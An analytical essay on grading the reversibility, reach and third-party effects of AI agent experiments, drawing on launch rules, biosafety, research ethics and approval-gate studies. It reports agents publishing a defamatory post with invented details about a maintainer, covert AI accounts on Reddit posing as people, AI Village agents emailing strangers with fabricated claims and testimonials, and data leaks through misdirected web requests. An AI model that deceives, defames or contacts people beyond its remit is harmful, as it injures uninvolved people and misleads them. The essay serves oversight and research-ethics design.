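The number of readers still matters, since a false accusation usually does its victim more damage as it spreads. The number of victims can also grow. Shambaugh warned that one person with a hundred such agents could affect thousands of people. A research proposal should estimate how many people the agent could expose and how many it could seriously harm. The N grade covers everyone affected, so the proposal has to give the estimate of serious harm beside it.

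### Limits on rocket launches

US launch rules show how regulators can protect a crowd and each person in it at the same time. All launch licensing now falls under a rule called Part 450, as the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA (2026), announced in March. eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the government's online text as of 13 August 2026, sets two main limits for each launch:

- **Collective risk:** the expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴, or an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches.
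- **Individual risk:** the probability that any particular member of the public becomes a casualty must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

Separate provisions cover aircraft and people who work at neighbouring operations.

The two limits are mathematically related. If person *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of becoming a casualty, the expected number of casualties is the sum of everyone's probabilities:

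*E* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*

A launch can nevertheless meet one limit and break the other, as these invented cases show.

| People at risk | Risk to each person | Expected casualties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in a million | 0.00005 | Meets both limits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | Breaks the collective limit |
| 10 | 5 in a million | 0.00005 | Breaks the individual limit |

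An operator therefore cannot justify a serious danger on the grounds that it affects only ten people, or ignore a tiny danger to each of a million people.

Operators must also protect the public from unlikely disasters. One way to comply is to show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Neither this calculation nor an N grade includes how likely the failure is.

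SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA on its launch rules, criticised this approach, arguing that a returning spacecraft with an extremely remote chance of failure can still exceed the 0.001 figure just by flying over populated land. Reach grades have the same weakness, because a reliable agent and an erratic one that send appointment reminders to the same 5,000 patients are both graded N4. This matters less than it does for a launch limit, because a high reach grade triggers a review instead of a ban, and the reviewers can consider the agent's track record.

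SpARC also urged the FAA to consider raising the two main limits. It said the limits reflect figures that federal launch sites adopted more than 15 years ago, and that overly strict limits hold the industry back. Agent researchers have even less basis for choosing a number. A launch operator can model where debris would fall, but nobody can calculate to within one in a million the chance that an agent will defame someone. Researchers can usefully borrow the separation of the two limits, but not the figures.

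### Biological risk groups

The WHO's classic system for laboratory microbes also rates danger to individuals and communities separately, but it uses words instead of probabilities. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, third edition* (2004) has four risk groups:

| Risk group | Individual risk | Community risk | Typical microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or low | None or low | Unlikely to cause disease |
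| 2 | Moderate | Low | Can cause disease, but treatment exists and spread is limited |
| 3 | High | Low | Usually causes serious disease, but does not ordinarily spread between people and is treatable |
| 4 | High | High | Usually causes serious disease, spreads readily and usually has no effective treatment |

Only the individual rating rises from group 2 to group 3, and only the community rating rises from group 3 to group 4. The definitions also depend on whether treatment exists, so one group number combines severity, spread and something close to reversibility.

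No group covers a microbe that poses little danger to each person but a high risk to the community. An agent that sends thousands of trivial but annoying messages has a similar profile, so a grading system for agents needs to allow for this combination.

Laboratories have four biosafety levels, from a basic teaching laboratory to one with airlocks and protective suits. As early as 2004, WHO warned against automatically matching a microbe's risk group to the biosafety level with the same number, a shortcut many people took. A group 2 microbe might need a level 3 laboratory, for example, if an experiment sprayed it into the air at high concentration.

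In the 2020 edition, WHO said the older classification had still led people to believe wrongly that a microbe's group directly determines the laboratory's level. WHO moved to assessing risks case by case, considering the microbe, the procedure and the competence of the staff. Laboratories now start from core requirements and add heightened or maximum measures if the assessment shows they are needed.

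A reach grade could easily become the same kind of shortcut. Two N3 experiments may need very different reviews if one agent sends event reminders and the other sends medical advice. But fully assessing every proposal would defeat the purpose of a trigger. WHO conceded that the old groups may be a logical starting point, and N grades seem best used as one too.

### When many small harms outweigh a grave one

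The main objection to counting people is that many trivial annoyances can outweigh a grave harm. Suppose one agent sends a slightly confusing survey to 2,000 people, and another sends a woman's new address to the violent former partner she is hiding from. The survey is graded N4 and the disclosure only N1.

Multiplying the number of people by the severity of the harm doesn't reliably fix this. If the survey of 2,000 people scores 1 for severity and the disclosure affecting one woman scores 1,000, the survey's total is twice as high. Raising the disclosure's score can reverse the order, but for any fixed scores, a large enough number of mildly annoyed people will outweigh the harm to the woman. Multiplying grades is even harder to justify, since N4 is not twice N2. Some schemes do multiply scores, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) does with impact and autonomy.

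It is better to record severity separately and read it alongside reach. Shang and colleagues do this by separating scale from "harm intensity", the harmfulness of what an action directly does. Leaked login details have the same harm intensity whether an agent sends them to one person or a thousand, and only the scale changes. They also give the vulnerability of the person affected its own category. Under this system, the survey is recorded as a trivial harm to many people and the disclosure as a grave harm to one very vulnerable person, so the number of people confused by the survey can't obscure the severity of the disclosure.

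Small harms still deserve some weight. If 700 people each spend two minutes on a pointless email, the agent has taken more than 23 hours of their time. None of them has much reason to complain, so the research team may never hear about it. Philosophers disagree about whether enough small harms can ever outweigh a grave one, but a trigger only determines what reviewers look at, so we can set one without resolving that question. High reach can justify a brief check even when the likely harm is mild, and the possibility of grave harm can justify a thorough review even at N1.

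## Outsiders: people who bear risk without having agreed

Suppose an agent mistakenly publishes someone's phone number, and that person gets nuisance calls for a week. If the number belongs to the researcher running the experiment, few people would be outraged, because the researcher knew what the agent could do and chose to run it. A participant who signed a consent form has more reason to complain, but the form mentioned the risk and the participant could have said no. A stranger would get the same calls without having been warned or given a choice.

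In *Third-Party Risks in Research*, the philosopher Hausman (2007) contrasts a risk that someone knows about, understands and accepts, often with some compensation, with one that is unknown, uncompensated and inescapable. Hausman concludes that the two call for different standards. Actual consent can fall short of full understanding. UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* mentions several surveys in which many research subjects did not fully understand the risks they had agreed to. But those subjects were at least given a consent form, which third parties are not.

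A proposed vaccine study shows how much stricter the standard can be for outsiders than for volunteers. In 2016, two US government research institutes received a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials*, put the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, at about one or two in 10,000 infections. They thought a large enough benefit to society could justify the volunteers' risks. For everyone else, such as a volunteer's partner, a fetus or a neighbour bitten by the same mosquito, they would accept the risk only if researchers could reduce it to "near-zero".

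The comparison is not exact, because Zika can harm a fetus far more than it usually harms an adult. But the reason they gave was that third parties generally cannot know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it. They added that risks people have not chosen tend to provoke an especially strong public backlash. The panel decided that the trial should not go ahead yet, because researchers did not know enough about how Zika spreads.

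### Grading the effect on outsiders

The outsider grades below are an illustration, like the reach grades, and have no published standard behind them.

| Grade | Whom the agent could affect | Ana's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No outsider | The agent practises on a copy of a booking site that no restaurant uses |
| T1 | Only outsiders who agreed beforehand | The agent books at a restaurant whose owner has agreed to accept its bookings |
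| T2 | Outsiders nobody asked, who can find out and get a remedy | The agent books at a restaurant that has never heard of the study, but the booking includes the team's phone number and the team pays for empty tables |
| T3 | Outsiders nobody asked, who have no such chance | The agent warns restaurants that Carl is a troublesome drunk, and Carl never learns why they turn him away |

The owner in the T1 example is still an outsider because she has accepted one particular effect without joining the study.

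As with the other measures, an affordance gets the worst grade its permissions allow. For example, if the booking form has a "special requests" box, the agent can write anything about Carl in it, so a tool that looks like T2 is T3. A team could fix this by giving the agent a version of the form with no free-text fields.

T2 requires timely notice and a timely remedy. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), a workshop report from the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), describes a professor of organisational behaviour who wanted to see how managers respond to complaints. The professor wrote to 200 top restaurants in one city, falsely claiming that a diner had caught severe food poisoning on an anniversary visit. The letters put the jobs of managers, chefs and waiting staff at risk, yet such research would not ordinarily count as involving human subjects.

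An agent with an email account could send the same 200 letters in minutes. The affordance would be T3, since a chef blamed for bad fish has no reason to suspect an experiment. Planning to apologize a month later would not lower the grade to T2, because the chef might already be out of work.

A team can sometimes lower the grade by shifting a risk onto someone who is able to accept it. Shah and colleagues considered enrolling only women in the Zika trial, because a male volunteer might infect a partner who didn't know that she and any pregnancy were in danger. If only women volunteered, the researchers could screen and counsel the person whose pregnancy was at risk, and ask for her consent. The equivalent for Ana's agent is to recruit thirty restaurants that agree to take its bookings. The scientific drawback is that owners who know about a study may treat the agent differently.

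### The dispute over review boards

Research ethicists have argued for two decades about who should protect bystanders. Kimmelman (2012), in *Beyond Human Subjects*, argues that research rules overlook bystanders because they were written in response to scandals in which scientists harmed the people they were studying. The rules therefore treat research as a private transaction between a researcher and a volunteer, overseen by a review board. Kimmelman compares the effects on everyone else to what economists call externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people outside it.

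Kimmelman's 2005 paper, *Medical Research, Risk, and Bystanders*, had raised the problem, and Hausman credits it with documenting such effects in detail across medicine, biology and the social sciences. One of the worst cases is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left men's syphilis untreated. According to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), the US government began paying reparations in 1975 to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

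Resnik and Sharp argued in *Protecting Third Parties in Human Subjects Research* (2006) that review boards should address these risks. In Hausman's summary, their argument rests on the general duty to avoid doing harm, which researchers owe to people whether or not they are enrolled in a study. To keep the job manageable, Resnik and Sharp would let boards ignore risks to people the research does not directly affect. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* describes a version of this argument limited instead to risks that researchers and boards can identify and prevent.

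Hausman accepted that bystanders need protection but thought review boards were the wrong bodies to provide it. He gave four reasons:

1. Protecting bystanders requires general policies, and boards have no formal way to make policy or coordinate their decisions.
2. Boards review only research on people, but research on plants, animals or nanotechnology can endanger bystanders too.
3. The interests of bystanders can compete with those of subjects, whom boards exist to protect.
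4. Bystanders usually cannot consent, so they need stricter safeguards, and a board responsible for both groups would probably apply the same standard to both.

One of Hausman's own examples shows how hard it is for a board to ignore risks to outsiders. Doctors at the University of Wisconsin wanted to keep a dying patient alive with a monkey's liver until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into humans. The board limited itself to considering the patient's risks only after hearing that others had been warned about the danger to the public.

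Most of Hausman's objections concern existing boards, so they have less force against a new committee for agent experiments. Such a committee could make outsiders its main concern and could review studies that have no human subjects. The second objection is even a reason to create one, since a study like the food-poisoning letters might never reach an ordinary board. The objection about policy is harder to answer, because a committee at one university can decide whether a study may make 300 test bookings, but not how many such studies a city's restaurants should have to put up with.

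Hausman also distinguished harm caused by carrying out research from harm caused by its findings, and thought boards even less suited to judging harm from findings. For example, an agent study might waste a restaurant's tables, and fraudsters might later copy its published method. The outsider grades cover only the wasted tables, so a committee worried about the fraudsters would need to assess the publication separately.

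Kimmelman was more willing to involve boards. Kimmelman wrote that when a technology is new and regulators have not caught up, researchers and boards should prepare to take moral responsibility for the safety of workers and the environment. Boards might also consider seeking consent from bystanders they can identify. However, Kimmelman warned that giving boards a wider job without more resources could weaken their protection of volunteers. Kimmelman also considered giving the work to other bodies, such as the committees that review biological hazards.

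Kimmelman's main example, gene-transfer trials, gives sceptics some support. These trials often use modified viruses that volunteers can shed, and some of the viruses had reached workers, but in 20 years nobody had reported a major incident of harm to a bystander. AI agents, however, have already harmed a bystander, as the post attacking Shambaugh showed.

### Where to set the limits

SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, agreed with Resnik and Sharp in 2022. It recommended that boards identify risks to "non-subjects" and try to minimise them, relying on more expert committees where those exist. It would limit this duty to risks greater than minimal, reasonably foreseeable and "causally proximal", meaning that the harm comes directly from the research. For example, the duty would cover an illness that a volunteer in an infection study passes to a relative, but not the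 relative's rare reaction to an unusual treatment for that illness.

Read literally, the outsider grades are too strict about trivial effects. An agent that opens a restaurant's web page uses a little of the server's capacity without the owner ever knowing, which would count as T3. Graders can avoid this by applying the limit on minimal risks, which means ignoring effects that are no worse than the ordinary risks of daily life. This would also excuse a single pointless email, but the reach grade still counts everyone who receives one.

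The limit on indirect harm fits agents badly. SACHRP treats a harm as remote if it depends on a chain of events, even a foreseeable one, but agents do much of their work by sending messages, which usually cause harm through someone else's decision. The chef loses a job because a manager believes the letter. On a strict reading, a board could ignore that harm, although the letter was meant to provoke a reaction from management. It seems better to include any harm that a reasonable person would expect to follow from the message, however many people have to act on it first.

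Foreseeability is a weaker guide with new technology. SACHRP says that people cannot ordinarily predict a risk that has never occurred, even if it later proves common. Before February 2026, few reviewers would have asked whether a coding agent might publish a character attack on a volunteer. Graders are less likely to miss such cases if they start from what an agent's permissions allow instead of what earlier agents have done.

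Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, proposed something close to a review trigger. Shah told UW Medicine that some scientists may overlook bystanders because there is "no accepted 'trigger'" for identifying the risk. Under the proposal, agencies that fund research would look for two features:

- a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves;
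- contentious risks combined with a benefit to society that depends heavily on circumstances.

A small group drawn from a national pool of ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives would then judge the study and publish its opinion.

The first feature closely resembles T3 but sensibly adds that the risk must be substantial. Giving the job to funders also avoids some of Hausman's objections, because a national agency can set policy and compare studies. But it would not work for a company that pays for its own agent experiments, since the funder and the researcher would be the same.

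According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026), US standards still do not require nonparticipants' consent or set a specific limit on the risks researchers may impose on them. The paper also repeats an observation by Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist who served on the Zika panel, that these standards are hard to reconcile with the idea that bystanders and participants matter equally.

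### The Menlo Report

Computing researchers have faced the same problem. Someone studying a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have hijacked, may never interact with another person. But a mistake could disrupt thousands of machines whose owners don't know that the machines have been hijacked or are being studied.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the principles of medical research ethics to research on information and communication technology. It kept respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and added respect for law and the public interest. It also extended respect for persons to people whom a study affects but does not target. In practice, this means listing everyone with a stake in the research before it starts, including network operators and the owners of affected machines.

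The Menlo Report suits agent experiments better than the Common Rule does, because it counts a restaurant owner as a stakeholder whenever the agent can book tables that then go unused. However, it gives researchers principles but no scale for ranking studies by their effects on outsiders.

### Why we can't ask everyone

A rule against imposing any risk on people who have not agreed to it would stop most of ordinary life. Each time Ana drives to a restaurant, for example, she slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way. She could not ask them all for consent, and if even one refused, she would have to stay home.

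Adding up harms and benefits avoids this problem but creates another. If only the total matters, a large enough benefit to the public can justify imposing a serious risk on a few people who gain nothing. Philosophers have little settled theory here. *Does benefit justify research with children?* points out that ethical theories have always been concerned with harm but have paid little attention to imposing a mere risk of harm.

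In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but allows exceptions. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can qualify because the people a driver endangers may also drive, or benefit from deliveries and ambulances.

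An ordinary restaurant booking qualifies too. Some customers never turn up, but taking reservations fills more tables than it wastes, and the owner can ask for deposits if that changes. If Ana's agent books a table and six people eat there, the owner has taken a known risk and gained the usual business from it.

Suppose a team has its agent make 300 bookings to study how it negotiates, then cancels them all an hour before dinner. The restaurants get no diners from these bookings and cannot impose a similar risk on the researchers in return, while the team gets the publications and better products. The experiment clearly fails Hansson's test. Unsolicited messages can fail it for the same reason, as did those emailed by agents in the AI Village, a public experiment with autonomous agents.

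The team might reply that everyone, including restaurants, gains from research that makes agents safer. This is reasonable because Hansson's test applies to the whole system, and a single exposure need not benefit the person exposed. But the test requires a system with some way of spreading the burden and some assurance that restaurants share in the gains, and a team that picks 300 restaurants because their booking sites are easy to automate has no such system.

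It would help to pay for the empty tables, limit each restaurant to one test booking, and keep a list of owners who don't want any more. The experiment might well pass with those changes. It could still be graded T2 without them if the owners had someone to call and could claim their losses afterwards. The outsider grades therefore leave out part of what makes imposing a risk fair, and reviewers of a T2 or T3 study should also ask what the outsiders gain from it.

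### Markers for other people in agent schemes

Designers of approval gates have started to treat effects on other people separately. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes a system that prices an agent's actions in advance and allows only those that fit a risk budget. The system sets a marker, *X*(*a*), to 1 if action *a* binds a third party that the system does not control, and to 0 otherwise. Chen's examples include the recipient of an email, a deal with a supplier and a filed legal document.

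When the marker is 1, the system by default pauses the agent and refers the action to a person, even if the action also involves money. Chen justifies this by arguing that one can in principle estimate a financial loss, but one side cannot cancel an obligation to someone else, whatever its budget. The system reads the marker from the tool's specification and ignores the agent's description of the action, so the agent cannot avoid the check by describing the action differently.

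The marker is simple to apply, but it loses most of what the outsider grades record. The grades in this table are again illustrations.

| Action | Chen's marker | Outsider grade |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a table with an owner who agreed to test bookings | 1 | T1 |
| Booking a table with an owner nobody asked, who can claim compensation | 1 | T2 |
| Secretly warning restaurants about Carl by email | 1 | T3 |
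| Deleting customers' reservations from a restaurant's own database, when the restaurant will compensate them | 0 | T2 |

The system does not distinguish between the first three actions, although the owner approved one of them and another could damage Carl's reputation for years. The marker is 1 in Carl's case only because the restaurants receive an email. Carl receives nothing, so the marker does not reflect the harm to him.

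The last row shows a different kind of error. The restaurant controls the database, so deleting the reservations binds nobody, but customers will arrive to find they have no table. A review trigger that relied on the marker alone would not flag the deletion, though Chen's system would still block it by default because it separately restricts destructive changes to data.

Zhang and colleagues kept more detail. Their first list of what can happen when an agent operates a phone covered effects on the interface and on the user, but not on anyone else. After the workshops they added a category called "Impact on Other Users", with three parts:

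- sharing content, such as posting a photo on a public feed;
- exposing other people's data, such as passing on a contact's details without their consent;
- changing how others see the user, for instance by posting strong opinions.

This distinguishes a leaked phone number from an unwanted photo, which Chen's marker cannot do. But the third part is mostly about harm to the user's own reputation. The category's name is also too narrow for a review trigger, because a restaurant owner who takes bookings by telephone may not be a "user". Although one of the examples mentions consent, the category does not separate people who agreed from people who did not, or account for whether they could get a remedy.

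A yes-or-no marker may be the best option for a gate that has to decide in seconds, but a team planning an experiment has weeks and can call the restaurants to ask.

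## Reading the web, posting in public and sending messages

Ana's dinner agent might read menus, post a review of the restaurant and email the guests. All three powers are common in agent experiments, but they get very different grades. The table lists the usual grade for each on the reversibility (R), reach (N) and outsider (T) scales, along with the main reasons to change that grade.

| Power | Usual grade | What raises it | What lowers it |
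|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the web | R0, N0, T0 | Private data the agent could leak, access to other people's records, heavy traffic | Already the lowest |
| Posting in public | R4, N4, T2 | Posts about people who may never see them, or posts that hide that an AI wrote them (T3) | A closed forum whose members have agreed |
| Sending messages | R4, T2, with reach set by the sending limit | Claims about people who never see the message (T3) | Writing only to people who opted in (T1) |

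### Reading the web

When the agent looks up a menu, it changes nothing and affects nobody. Waghmare and Sufi class a tool for fetching web pages as R0, and it is also N0 and T0 if graders ignore the trivial load on the restaurant's server.

Some tools that seem only to read can also change things. An AI assistant helping Waghmare and Sufi with their ratings recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page, but missed an option that saves the results to a file. They also warn that a database command can begin like a simple lookup and still run a function that changes something. Opening a link can also have an effect, such as confirming a reservation. Graders should therefore check what a reading tool can do rather than rely on its name.

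Reading can also leak private data. To open a page, a browser sends the page's address to the website's server, and that address can contain other text. If Ana types "quiet table for Carl's birthday" into a restaurant's search box, those words often become part of the address, and the restaurant can keep them. An agent that has read Ana's seating notes could send them out the same way, by mistake or because someone tricked it. This disclosure would belong in R4. Reach would depend on how many people the notes describe. The outsider grade would be T3, since Carl would probably never find out.

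The agent may also see records that other people expected to stay private. Suppose it logs in to a restaurant's booking system to look for a free table, and the system shows it the names and phone numbers of 400 customers. R4, N3 and T3 seem more accurate here than R0. The agent has changed nothing, which makes this R0 on a strict reading, but the customers have lost some privacy that nobody can give back.

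When a team publishes full logs of what its agent does, anything the agent reads may also become public. On Christmas Day 2025, an agent in the AI Village set out to thank Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, by email. It found his address in the public record of a code change, where addresses can appear even if the programmer's profile hides them. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the search from logs on the project's website and removed the address before quoting them.

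Heavy traffic is a simpler problem. If 20 copies of an agent each check the same restaurant's booking page twice a second, the site receives 20 × 2 × 3,600 = 144,000 requests an hour. A small site might slow down or crash, and the owner could lose a night's bookings without knowing why. The team running the agent can prevent this by capping requests. If the team also includes its contact details in each request, an owner who notices a problem can get in touch.

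### Web reading in 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested how much it matters whether an approval gate treats web reading as a possible leak. They took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents from two public benchmarks and worked out where various gates would have paused for approval. In 1,209 runs, the agent had an ordinary task and nobody interfered. The other 949 included an attempt to misdirect the agent, which succeeded in 47 runs. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those.

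A plain read/write rule lets the agent read freely but requires approval before the agent changes anything. The researchers' "session guard" also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard requires approval for any call that could send data out, including a visit to a web page, unless the destination is on an approved list. The list was empty in this test.

| Gate | Harmful actions it would have paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
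|---|---|---|
| Asks only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Every web visit classed as R4 | 29 | 1,911 |
| Web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard caught 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule and made only nine more approval requests in the ordinary runs. However, its whole advantage in catching harmful actions depends on how Waghmare and Sufi modelled web reading. When they treated web visits as ordinary reading, the number it caught dropped back to 18. The result is a good reason to take leaks through web requests seriously, but it does not show that the guard is better in general.

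Requests may not be as rare in other experiments. Classing every web visit as R4 produced only 20 more requests than treating web visits as harmless, although the agents made 8,761 tool calls in the ordinary runs, which suggests they hardly used the web. An agent that reads 200 pages a day for a literature review could trigger far more requests. It is also impossible to tell from the replay what an agent would have done after a pause, and the replay leaves out the 18 successful attempts that the researchers could not trace to one action.

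Both rules would interrupt most work. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without an approval request under the session guard and 118 under the read/write rule.

A team can avoid many of these interruptions by designing the experiment differently. An agent with no private data has little to leak, so its web reading can stay at R0. If the agent needs private data, the team can limit it to a short list of trusted sites. Reviewers should grade web reading R4 when an agent has private data and can read the whole web.

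### Posting in public

A public post discloses its contents to anyone who reads it, so it is R4 and N4. The readers never agreed to be part of an experiment, so even a harmless restaurant review is at least T2. To stay at T2, the post should be labelled as written by an AI and include the team's contact details, so that the restaurant's owner can ask for a correction. An agent that can post anything about anyone is T3.

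The February 2026 post attacking Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, is T3. The agent had searched the web for personal information about him, and in the post it accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their explanation. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had isolated the agent on its own virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not other people's. When the agent told them about a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not asked for the attack or read it before it appeared.

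A reviewer who knew only the agent's main task, finding and fixing bugs, would probably have missed the danger. A list of its affordances would have included a public blog, which is R4 and N4, and the reviewer could then have asked why the blog had to be public. The operator had told the agent to blog often because a blog was more convenient to read than messages from the agent, but a private log would have been just as convenient.

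The agent's instructions might not have alarmed a reviewer. They called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down, but also not to be unpleasant or leak private information. Shambaugh found them remarkably tame, with none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

Shambaugh learned of the post quickly because the agent linked to it in the discussion of its rejected code. But T2 requires both notice and a remedy, and he had no dependable remedy. He did not know who ran the agent, and the post stayed up even after the agent apologised. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

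The extent of the operator's involvement is still uncertain. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. If there was an agent, its grade doesn't depend on who had the idea, because the same permissions allowed the post either way.

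### Undisclosed AI on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich had AI accounts join these debates without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the comments, after the forum's moderators released them. The collection contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in 1,515 threads.

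For each thread, the Zurich team's system wrote 16 possible replies, used a language model to pick the best, and posted it after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, the system tailored replies to the likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person it was replying to, which other models inferred from that person's earlier posts.

Many of the comments look harmless on their own, such as one defending the seasoning on Costco's chicken. A person reviewing them one at a time at an approval gate could easily have let them through.

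The deception was about who was writing the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a background, in 43% of the comments, and appealed to personal experience, which it did not have, in 65%. They used a language model to label the comments, then checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors.

The experiment would get grades of R4, N4 and T3. The accounts posted in 1,515 threads, so they probably argued directly with more than 1,000 people, not counting silent readers. Users can mark comments that changed their minds, and the reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 marks per account. Reddit later banned the accounts, but a ban can't restore someone's earlier opinion or reveal what they would have thought otherwise.

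Jaidka and Ahmed describe the experiment as halted after a backlash, but in their timeline it ended before the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators told the forum about it on 26 April. Users could not object while it was running, so T3 fits better than T2.

Labelling the accounts as AI would have lowered the grade to T2, but people may argue differently when they know they are talking to a machine. It might be better to recruit users who agree to debate a mixture of people and AI accounts without knowing which is which. That would be T1 if only those users could see the debate. Jaidka and Ahmed would also consult the community, because secret AI accounts can harm a whole forum as well as the individuals they argue with. The outsider scale misses this kind of harm because it covers only effects on individuals.

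### Sending messages

Sending a message is graded R4 for reversibility, for the same reason as posting, but a strict sending limit can keep its reach as low as N1. For effects on third parties, messaging strangers is T2 if the message identifies the sender and offers a way to complain, and messaging people who signed up to hear from the agent is T1. As with posts, the grade rises to T3 if the agent is free to write anything about other people.

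AI agents already email strangers. Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces an email he got from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The email lists three rules the agent had to follow, none of which stopped it from emailing people it didn't know: it must not borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or get around identity checks, or claim to be human.

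The AI Village provides a much fuller record. Sage, a non-profit, has run it since April 2025, and anyone can watch. Sage gives agents built on various companies' models their own computers and email accounts, puts them in a group chat, and usually sets them a new goal every week or two.

According to AI Digest, the Sage website that hosts the project, the agents' goal from 20 October 2025 was to reduce global poverty. From 3 November it was to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents built a benefits eligibility checker and later a game, and promoted both by email. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up information, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

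One charity, Heifer International, replied and turned down the benefits tool. One agent still told the others that Heifer had "validated" it, and they repeated the claim with increasing exaggeration. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, quotes a later version in which Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The agents also made up testimonials from teachers for the game.

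The charities that received these emails could ignore them or write back, so T2 is reasonable for them. But Heifer had little chance of finding out that the agents were using its name in emails to other organisations, so the autumn campaign as a whole was T3. Its reach was N2 if we count the few dozen people who got an email, and N3 if we count the 300 attempts. Reviewers should count attempts, because most of the emails failed only because the agents invented addresses, and a more capable agent would look up real ones.

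### The thank-you emails

On 22 December, Sage asked the agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, counting only those that the recipient confirmed they appreciated. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) includes a summary by a Claude model, which may contain errors. According to the summary, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, including to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the programmer Linus Torvalds. The only confirmed warm reply by Christmas Day came from someone with a chair-caning business.

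Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, received his email on Christmas Day. He responded with a public post that ended, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, sent the agent a one-word reply, "Stop."

A reviewer could have anticipated this scale from the first day, when one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent 24 emails. At that pace, all ten agents would have sent 24 × 10 × 5 = 1,200 emails over the five days, which is N4.

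The emails would have been harder to anticipate from the affordances alone. A week earlier, the agents had been playing each other at online chess, and their email accounts caused no such trouble. The new goal led to the emails, because an agent can hardly get a stranger to confirm an act of kindness without contacting them. The choice of model also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails during the autumn campaigns, all of them truthful. A trigger based on affordances would give the chess week and the kindness week the same grade, so reviewers also need to see what the team is asking the agents to do.

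Willison objected that the experiment was wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought Tekofsky's article missed the point by concentrating on the false statements in the autumn emails. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, so the real fault was letting them email strangers without a person reviewing the messages first. He also criticised Sage for signing the emails with the model's name, because some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

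Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. Sage gives them email accounts to see how well they handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but accepted that Sage should probably have acted when the agents began emailing charities in the autumn. Hawking quotes him in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* as saying that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

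Binksmith is probably right about the time, but Pike was complaining about the AI industry and the insult of being thanked by a machine, which the time taken doesn't measure. The research's value is also a weak defence for that week, since Sage could have learned a lot about the agents' idea of kindness by having them write to volunteers.

The Christmas emails caused far more public anger than the autumn ones but were probably less harmful. An unwanted thank-you note is easy to delete, but a charity that believed Heifer had tested the benefits tool might have used it to tell poor families what help they could get. Complaints are therefore a poor substitute for grading, partly because famous programmers can draw attention to their complaints, while a charity may not know it was misled.

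### What Sage changed

On 26 December, Sage told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, which would have taken up the time of volunteers like Shambaugh. Sage then banned those too. A rule about one channel can move the problem to another, so a trigger should cover every way an agent can contact people.

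The agents next tried a better approach, suggested by someone who had contacted one of them. They built a web form where people could ask for help and tick boxes to give consent. They asked Sage for permission to launch it but had no answer by the end of the day. A service like this would be T1, as long as the agents wrote only to people who had used the form.

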